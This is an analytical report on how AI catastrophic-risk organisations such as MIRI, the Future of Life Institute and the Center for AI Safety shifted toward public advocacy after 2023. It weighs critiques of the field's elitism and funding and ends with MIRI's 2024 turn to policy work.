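# How Catastrophic-Risk AI Organisations Turned to the Public After 2023

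## Why catastrophic-risk organisations kept their distance from the public before 2023

Catastrophic-risk AI organisations aim mainly to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or comparable harm. They developed in the 2000s and 2010s around a small circle of researchers and donors, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. For most of that time they did technical research and tried to persuade scientists, companies and officials in private. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI became a subject of ordinary conversation. From 2023 many of these organisations sought public support. They paid for opinion polls, testified to legislatures, published popular books and backed petitions, protests and election campaigns. This was a large change for a field in which many people had thought mass advocacy unwise. The field's critics accuse a small, wealthy group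 of defining AI risk for everyone else.

### The organisations

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its early work gave rise to alignment, the attempt to make AI act according to human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an academic centre at Oxford that studied threats to humanity, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies policy on advanced AI, began inside FHI and later became independent. The physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, and it addressed the public more readily than the others. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit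 led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, was founded only in 2022.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its then head, Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced in 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that movement makes up a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

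### Inside game, outside game and the law

Campaigners distinguish between an inside game, which seeks change from within companies, government and expert bodies, and an outside game, which seeks it through public pressure. Some hope an outside game will move the Overton window, the range of positions people can take in public without being dismissed. An official may privately favour strict rules on AI for years before it becomes safe to propose them.

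Before 2023 the field sought influence almost entirely through insiders rather than the public. In August 2022 Scott Alexander's essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared AI safety to an imagined climate politics in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community", and their staff went to the same parties and changed jobs between the two. AI safety and the AI companies were similarly close. Two of the largest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped to found both companies, as well as Anthropic.

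American law put limits on public campaigning, though loose ones. Charities may lobby, but lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of their work, and, as The Conversation points out, "substantial" has no official definition. A charity that wants a fixed limit can choose the expenditure test in section 501(h) of the tax code. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the test allows lobbying worth 20 per cent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its purposes, falling in steps to 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore put $250,000 into lobbying, while one that spends $50 million may put in only 2 per cent of its budget. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it overspends heavily across four years. Private foundations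 owe tax on any lobbying expenditure, under a Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces.

The legal definition of lobbying is narrow, however. Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying urges other people to press their legislators, and the tax code limits spending on it to a quarter of a charity's total lobbying allowance. A book, film or poll that takes no side on a bill doesn't count towards the allowance. So the law gave charities a reason not to run large campaigns for legislation, but no reason to stay away from the public.

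### The reasons for wariness

MIRI had once been the most outward-looking of these groups. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI, which it sold at the end of 2012. A few months later MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and turn to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that could improve itself repeatedly and still keep humane values. It doubted that additional outreach would be very valuable, and noted that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had begun doing such work with university prestige that MIRI lacked.

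Under this lay a belief that technical work was what counted and that hardly anyone was doing it. In a conversation of October 2013, of which Open Philanthropy (2013) holds the transcript, one of MIRI's staff explained the turn to technical research partly by the need to start making progress "since no one else will". For somebody who expects the outcome to depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics, a million sympathetic newspaper readers are not much help. (MIRI itself gave up this position a decade later.)

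The quality of the audience worried MIRI too. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes how Yudkowsky had spent the early years appealing directly to people about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive work. The appeals drew people interested in future technology, but their replies to basic arguments resembled "the output of a free association task". MIRI blamed "inferential distance", meaning that too many unfamiliar steps separated common knowledge from the conclusion. It tried to close that gap indirectly. Yudkowsky wrote long essays on clear reasoning and a work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and MIRI handed out more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. According to the review, new donors and researchers who were asked how they had first come across MIRI's circle most often named the fan fiction. This is decent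 evidence about recruitment, but it has little bearing on whether a broad public could have grasped the argument, because MIRI was counting useful recruits and was not interested in measuring how many people it had persuaded.

Fear of ridicule is harder to document from the time, perhaps because people seldom write it down, but the field did have a poor reputation among academics. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded it as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. MIRI's case for mathematics is consistent with this. Its strategic research had trouble getting academic attention because it was speculative and rested on contested assumptions, whereas a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring about the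 end of the world. This reputation gave the field reason to avoid anything that recalled *The Terminator*.

The worry about partisan polarisation came from the example of climate change, about which many Americans grew more sceptical as the scientific evidence strengthened. By the spring of 2023, writers on the field's own forums were drawing the comparison explicitly, warning that AI risk was not yet tied to either party but that clumsy or condescending advocacy might tie it to one. This was as much a reason to be careful about tone as to stay silent, and some of the people who raised it wanted more public work.

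By 2022 the most serious objections to public campaigning concerned the AI companies. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that readers most often asked why the AI safety movement did not fight AI developers as environmentalists fight oil firms. He answered that the companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and that the movement might lose both if it declared war on them. He added that most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but might come to see its advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. A shaming campaign would also do the most harm to the firms "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and pass the lead to less careful rivals. He asked whether one would rather see superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He said he had made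 the dates up, and the argument depends heavily on them, because a delay of thirty years instead of four might give alignment research time to succeed.

Four months later, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had heard against any attempt to slow AI, to dispute them in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She quoted the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail because everybody likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Others had told her that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors, let alone any real fraction of humanity. She also suspected motives that nobody would offer as an argument, such as a dislike of conflict and the discomfort of siding, even superficially, with Luddism.

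Grace used simple two-player games to respond to the fear of a race. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Building alone therefore gains nine. If both build, each loses one, but a player who abstains while the other builds loses ten. So each should build regardless of what the other does. Suppose instead that building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, in which case both players lose ten. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit and would do better to abstain. But if the other player builds, building loses six on average and abstaining loses ten. The best move is to do what the other player does, and mutual restraint becomes stable if each can trust the other to keep to it. With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction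 is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and match the other player in between.

Grace stressed that the numbers were invented. The games still show that "others will race anyway" cannot settle the matter without an estimate of the danger. The people who used that argument against public campaigns often thought the danger was high.

The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was unsure for a different reason. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI through its retreat from outreach, later ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* quotes him asking in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, and it is hard to ask the public to demand regulation without knowing the answer.

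### Choice, or lack of means

MIRI kept its distance partly by choice. It gave up its conference and stopped trying to enlarge its following. But it had also tried to reach outsiders and failed. Its review mentions two events in 2013 to which it invited several major journalists, but neither led to a major press story. MIRI's general talks that year reached about 200 people, by a count from memory, and conversations about superintelligence at networking events seemed to produce nothing.

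In mid-2023, when journalists and governments were suddenly paying attention, people in the field argued online about why they had prepared so little. Hindsight affected all their accounts, as the person who raised the question admitted, because by then a public campaign seemed an obvious thing to have prepared. Some remembered being actively discouraged. In 2022, a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk had drawn objections that it seemed like political advocacy. Others remembered having nobody to do the work. Around 2019, staff at FHI foresaw that the quarrel between researchers on AI's present harms and researchers on catastrophe could get much worse once AI became news. One of them proposed helping people from each camp attend the other's conferences, or writing papers that explained one camp's concerns in the other's language, but no one had the time.

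Expectations about the technology also contributed. In the early 2000s, many people in the field imagined that a small group with a clever idea would build the decisive system, perhaps in secret, and that it would then improve itself very fast. Voters would have no influence over such a project. Before ChatGPT, the average person also cared far more about health care and the economy than about AI, so a campaign launched in 2015 might have found no audience. A few participants denied that there had been any failure, and pointed to sympathetic press coverage and the British government's new funding for AI safety. The Center for AI Safety had started preparing for a public audience in 2022.

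The shortage of people only partly explains why these organisations kept their distance from the public. By 2016 the field had a wealthy funder, Open Philanthropy, which paid for work it thought important. It later gave GovAI about $2.5 million, for example, for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. If the leading organisations had thought public work was urgent, they could have hired people to do it.

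### The exceptions

Catastrophic-risk organisations were wary of the public, but they did not avoid it entirely. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and another that July supporting a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film for a mass audience in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. Viewers could picture the danger of such weapons without knowing any theory of superintelligence.

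Popular books appeared throughout the period, including James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord of FHI. MIRI held a launch event for Barrat's book in the same year it cut back on outreach. According to its review, it also planned to publish something to coincide with the science-fiction film *Transcendence*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became the best known of these books, but MIRI classed its help with promoting it as outreach to researchers.

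GovAI surveyed the public about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results from 2,000 American adults, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. They expected the public to become more influential over AI policy, as it had over immigration and trade. In the survey, 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it, while 82 per cent agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Support for developing AI was much higher among college graduates (57 per cent) than among people with a high-school education or less (29 per cent), and higher among men than women.

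Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. About a third of respondents (34 per cent) thought it would be harmful on balance, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction; 26 per cent thought it would be good. Zhang and Dafoe called their findings more suggestive than conclusive, and people who choose an answer about extinction in a survey may never think about it again. Still, many Americans were already uneasy four years before Grace's acquaintances were telling her that the public could not be persuaded.

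It was less clear that arguments about extinction could turn that unease into support for particular policies. In an experiment within the survey, some respondents read about the risks of a US-China AI arms race before answering, which slightly reduced their support for more American investment in military AI. Others read a message about AI's threat to humanity, which had no detectable effect on their policy preferences.

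## The charge of elitism and what would answer it

MIRI worried that the public could not follow its arguments, while the field's critics worried that a small group had decided what the arguments were about before anyone else could join in. The most detailed version of this charge came from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Cremer and Kemp, researchers at FHI and at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both thought the study of human extinction was vital, but they objected that researchers had defined "risk" in a way that assumed moral beliefs most people do not share.

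### Cremer and Kemp on the meaning of risk

The argument starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Bostrom considers development desirable if it reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of peace and equality without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes.

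Cremer and Kemp trace this definition to three beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, such as digital minds or much longer lives. Total utilitarianism holds that we should produce as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is or when they live. Strong longtermism adds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Given these beliefs, the possible size of the future population makes even a tiny reduction in extinction risk very valuable. One low estimate puts that population at 10¹⁶ people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive.

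The evidence that few people share these beliefs is too weak to support the argument. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a fraction of that group. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured whether the general public holds these beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism's premises. They are still probably right that the combination is rare, because it requires accepting all three beliefs.

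Opponents of slavery were once a small minority, and that didn't make them wrong or undemocratic. Cremer and Kemp grant that the number of people who hold a view has no bearing on whether it is correct. They object to relying on one contested view to choose risks and remedies for everybody, when philosophers cannot agree on a moral theory.

Cremer and Kemp's best example is Ord's treatment of AI in *The Precipice*. Ord ranked AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years and acknowledged that slowing its development could help, but he recommended research on aligned AI rather than delay, a moratorium or democratic control. Cremer and Kemp noticed that people in the same field were often more willing to stop dangerous biology research. They suspected that this reflected what researchers wanted, because advanced AI, unlike experiments on viruses, is central to the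 techno-utopian future. This is a guess about motive, and the fear of an arms race that Grace examined would explain much of the pattern.

Cremer and Kemp also feared that the prospect of extinction could be used to justify almost anything. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials can catch anyone about to use a civilisation-destroying technology. Cremer and Kemp call the dangers that such remedies create "response risks". Their historical example is the nuclear bomb, to which the United States responded with great secrecy and by giving the president alone the power to launch an attack.

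Cremer and Kemp borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They find the field "decidedly elitist" by this standard, and also elitist in the ordinary sense, because its main research centres were in a few elite universities and it depended heavily on very rich donors. In reply to the possible objection that scholars decide nothing, they point out that the field's ideas had already entered a report by the UN Secretary-General and that a think tank was carrying its advice to the British government. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

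Cremer and Kemp propose first separating questions that Bostrom's definition combines. Risk analysts can study how likely a catastrophe is and how it might lead to extinction. Why extinction would be bad, and which futures are worth wanting, are moral questions that need another kind of discussion. Researchers should also state their moral assumptions, learn from climate science and disaster planning, and recruit people with different values. Above all, their policy proposals should pass through deliberative assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens". Cremer and Kemp treat democracy as a matter of degree, so a procedure can become more democratic without being perfectly democratic.

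Cremer and Kemp argue partly from fairness, since ordinary people will bear the risks. They also argue that diverse groups judge better, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a less varied group of individually better ones. But Hong and Page's problem-solvers share a goal, while Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people want different futures. Their stronger argument is the practical one that voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill a large share of them, and they cite research that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

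A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the paper never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The omission matters because, if extinction is bad partly because it would prevent future people from living, the people with the most at stake have no vote, and a living majority may neglect them. But future generations have not appointed longtermists to represent them, and longtermists have to guess what future people would want, just as a citizens' assembly would.

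The charge about values is also weaker against a group that talks only about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree extinction is worth avoiding, whatever they think about colonising space. But people disagree about proposed remedies, because they weigh the drawbacks of halting AI development or introducing surveillance differently.

### A close-knit field and its money

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the field works from day to day in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, finds the field's online forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers posted to the same forums. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, the team analysed how the community recruits people and produces knowledge through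 forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that these practices reinforce one another and hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Its members then take its ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

Ahmed explained her reasons in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX later collapsed, began giving large sums to the field. Ahmed wanted to see how the money affected a group that was already tight-knit and well placed. Some recipients were computer science professors who used it to buy themselves out of teaching. She said they saw it as just another grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it.

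*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for researchers, draws a warning about monoculture from the study. A community that relies heavily on trust and reputation may stop noticing outside objections. Still, other sciences also have prizes, mentors and favourite books. The study explains how beliefs spread through the field, not whether they are true.

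Specialists may also see a danger before anyone else does. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. A public vote could not have discovered that risk. But independent colleagues could check the chemists' work, and such checks are harder to get where the people who make the forecasts also review the papers and judge the prizes.

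There are signs of its influence on governments, but the extent of that influence is hard to measure. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs in a bipartisan Senate plan for AI, which drew attention for its emphasis on innovation but included a section on risks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, noted that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on extinction risk, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. But Bengio is also among the most distinguished AI researchers, so the Commission had other reasons to want him.

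Private money has paid for some of the advice legislators receive. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, which place specialists in Congress at an outside body's expense. He did not say how he had reached the figure, but he asked how many other views this spending crowded out. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s, and legislators can ignore a fellow's advice. But the funder can choose which kind of expert Congress gets for free, and voters have no part in that choice.

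Cremer had already described how dependence on a few donors could put pressure on critics. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post about the paper, she wrote that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She said she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. One funder replied publicly that whoever had said this "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, offered to consider paying for critiques. One reader argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Another answered that this would give them exactly the power the paper objected to.

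The funders' assurances deserve some weight, and Cremer named no critic who had lost a grant. But a researcher with few possible donors has reason to be careful about criticising them, even if all of them are broad-minded. Cremer therefore asked for changes that did not depend on anyone's goodwill. She wanted to break up the large funding bodies, make their decisions transparent, protect whistle-blowers and give ordinary members some control over spending.

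### The ethics researchers' reply to the pause letter

Researchers who study AI's present harms made a different complaint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models. Three days later four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute.

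They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and drew attention to imagined digital minds (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter asserted priorities that benefited supporters of the institute, to which Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

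Cremer and Kemp wanted more people to help decide how to deal with extinction, while the four authors doubted that extinction should be the subject. An organisation could address the first complaint but not the second, for example by asking a perfectly representative group of citizens only about superintelligence. More people would take part, but the organisation would keep agenda control, the power to decide which questions and options people consider.

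*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) showed that the choice of subject has legal consequences by comparing two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety issues. SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced AI models, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. The paper also cited a speech Kamala Harris gave as vice-president in connection with Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

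Some of this criticism goes too far. A future danger can be larger than a present one, and most statements of priorities benefit the people who issue them. The four critics were AI specialists, not a random sample of the public, so the charge of being unrepresentative applies to them too. But they had the advantage of being able to point to people AI systems had already harmed, whereas the Future of Life Institute was asking everyone to trust a forecast.

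### Four tests

These critics wanted different things, and none of them set out conditions that would satisfy the others. This report infers from their arguments four tests of whether an organisation has answered the charge of elitism, though none of the critics proposed this list.

- Whose values define the problem?
- Who takes part in the work?
- Who pays, and who holds the organisation to account?
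- Can the public change or refuse the aim?

The test of values, which comes from Cremer and Kemp's analysis of definitions and from the dispute over the pause letter, applies to technical terms as well as slogans. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work", which already ranks some human activities above others. An organisation does better on this test if it says which of its claims depend on a contested view of the good life and its case still holds for people who reject that view.

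Participation is easier to observe. Ahmed's study and Landemore's definition of an elite both concern who takes part, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that warned of the risks before it had built a broad coalition. But numbers alone can mislead, because a group may recruit ten thousand people from every part of the country and give them nothing to do except repeat its message.

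The test of money and accountability comes mainly from Cremer's forum post. Someone other than the donor should be able to see where the money goes and object to it, although a claim is not false just because a wealthy donor is behind it. Members who elect a board can provide this check, and outside reviewers whose income does not depend on the field can do so to a lesser degree.

The test of refusal follows from Cremer and Kemp's demand that proposals await the approval of ordinary citizens, since approval means little if citizens cannot withhold it. This test is the hardest for catastrophic-risk organisations, because people who believe a mistake would kill everyone will be reluctant to let an ill-informed majority make it, and will be tempted to blame every refusal on poor communication. But if an organisation will not accept a refusal, it is seeking the public's support while keeping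 the decision to itself.

### Arnstein's ladder

The American planner Sherry Arnstein dealt with the same problem in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). She had seen officials invite poor residents into housing and anti-poverty programmes without letting them decide much. So she ranked forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power they gave people.

On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials engineer people's support or try to correct their attitudes. Arnstein did not regard either as participation. She called the next three rungs tokenism. Informing gives people facts but no way to answer, consultation asks for their views without promising to act on them, and placation gives a few citizens seats on a committee while officials keep the final decision. Citizens have real power on the top three rungs. They negotiate and share decisions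 with officials in partnership, have the dominant say over a programme under delegated power, and are in full charge under citizen control.

Suppose an organisation wants a halt to the development of more capable AI models and commissions a poll about it. The poll belongs on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, where she put attitude surveys. Respondents can say no, but they cannot change the question or make anybody act on the answer. If the organisation words the questions to get a headline and withholds the results it dislikes, the poll belongs on the manipulation rung instead.

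A petition is harder to place on Arnstein's ladder, because she was writing about officials who invite citizens in, and petitioners usually come uninvited. A petition to the government amounts to consultation at best, since ministers may read it and do nothing. The signatories have even less power over the organisation that wrote it. They can only sign the text or decline, which puts them on the rung of informing. People who draft their own petition do not have this second problem.

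A citizens' assembly chosen by lot has delegated power if the government has promised to carry out its conclusions and its members can reject a halt altogether. If they can only choose between a halt of six months and one of two years, somebody else has already made the main decision, and the assembly is closer to partnership. An assembly that only advises ranks lower, as placation or consultation, however good its discussions are.

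Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, but not how representative or well informed they are. A poll of two thousand randomly chosen adults may reflect the country better than a million signatures from people who chose to sign. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. A private organisation cannot force a government to follow an assembly's decision, but it can promise in advance to change or drop its own demand if a randomly chosen group hears the evidence and rejects it.

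## The change of strategy in 2023 and 2024

The pause letter that drew the ethics researchers' reply appeared in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and two weeks after it released a stronger model, GPT-4. By then anyone with an internet connection could try a chatbot and form an opinion. MIRI had cut back its public outreach in 2013, but within ten months of the letter it decided that policy and communications would probably matter more than its research.

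### Three appeals in one spring

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but not for a halt to AI research in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm.

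The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter became public, explains that the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Early counts are a little unreliable because somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. By August 2026 the total had reached 31,810.

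The letter made a democratic argument. Its signatories asked whether we should automate away all jobs, or develop minds that might replace us, and said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", meaning the heads of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, was also unelected. The letter proposed that companies and experts write the safety rules, and it offered no way for the public to decide.

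Six months later Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked Tegmark what he had tried to accomplish. Tegmark answered that many people were anxious about AI but feared being branded "Luddite scaremongers", and that he had wanted to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said he had never expected an immediate pause. In the letter's first week, however, the institute had described a pause by the competing companies as its "central hope". Tegmark could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but the failure of the letter's main demand also gave him a reason to remember a more modest aim.

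The letter may have done well on the modest aim. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Axios also pointed to worried voters, the safety commitments the White House sought from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China hurrying to finish their rules. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have produced much of this without the letter, and the European Commission had already proposed its AI law in 2021. The letter and the new models came out too close together to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

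Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, he conceded that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every sale of the specialised chips, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. He wrote that states should be willing to bomb a forbidden data centre from the air if a country outside the agreement built one, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

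Yudkowsky also explained why he was addressing ordinary readers. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk of extinction from AI, they often replied that maybe we should not build it, then. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. A decade earlier, MIRI had compared the replies it got from enthusiasts to free association.

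In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who put the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent called the article's plan "absolutely insane" on his own estimate, but granted that it made sense for someone who put the chance above 99 per cent. Others expected it to drive away people who sympathised with safety research but also wanted AI's benefits. One reader showed the article to four friends outside the field. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everybody, but favoured slowing down because experts were worried. Another found it intuitive that a powerful and poorly understood technology was dangerous, but thought the article overwrought. Four friends are a small sample, but their reactions suggest that people could agree to caution without following Yudkowsky's argument or accepting his remedy.

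On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of thirty proposed interventions "dilutes the message", and that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. Because the statement proposed no remedies, a company could sign it without changing what it did.

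Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Its preamble, reprinted by the technology site htxt, gave a related aim, to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the severest risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who worries about extinction but thinks that colleagues find the idea ridiculous will keep quiet, which helps convince other worried researchers that they are alone. A public list of names can end this silence even if nobody changes their opinion of the risk. The organisers said in the online post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window.

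The statement was partly intended for the public. Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. But most of the release described the signatories' credentials. They included Turing Award winners and writers of standard textbooks. The statement warned ordinary people of the risk but did not suggest anything they could do about it.

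Some observers distrusted the experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. Suspicion of the chief executives was reasonable, since they were racing to build the systems they warned about. It is harder to justify for Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

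### MIRI's new priorities

MIRI had lost faith in technical work before 2023. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its chief executive, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and late the next year Yudkowsky said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He then published an essay on how to "die with dignity". A critical reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised him as believing that humanity was very likely doomed, that nobody had a plan that could plausibly work, and that the right course was to maximise the log odds of survival.

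If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time the odds double. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent therefore counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Someone who measures progress this way will still work hard on a plan that will almost certainly fail, if it is better than the alternatives.

That is close to how MIRI justified its change of course on 5 January 2024. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Until recently it had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. Two things had changed its mind. Alignment research now seemed very unlikely to succeed in time, and communication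 had gone better than it expected. (In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who expected it to take 52.)

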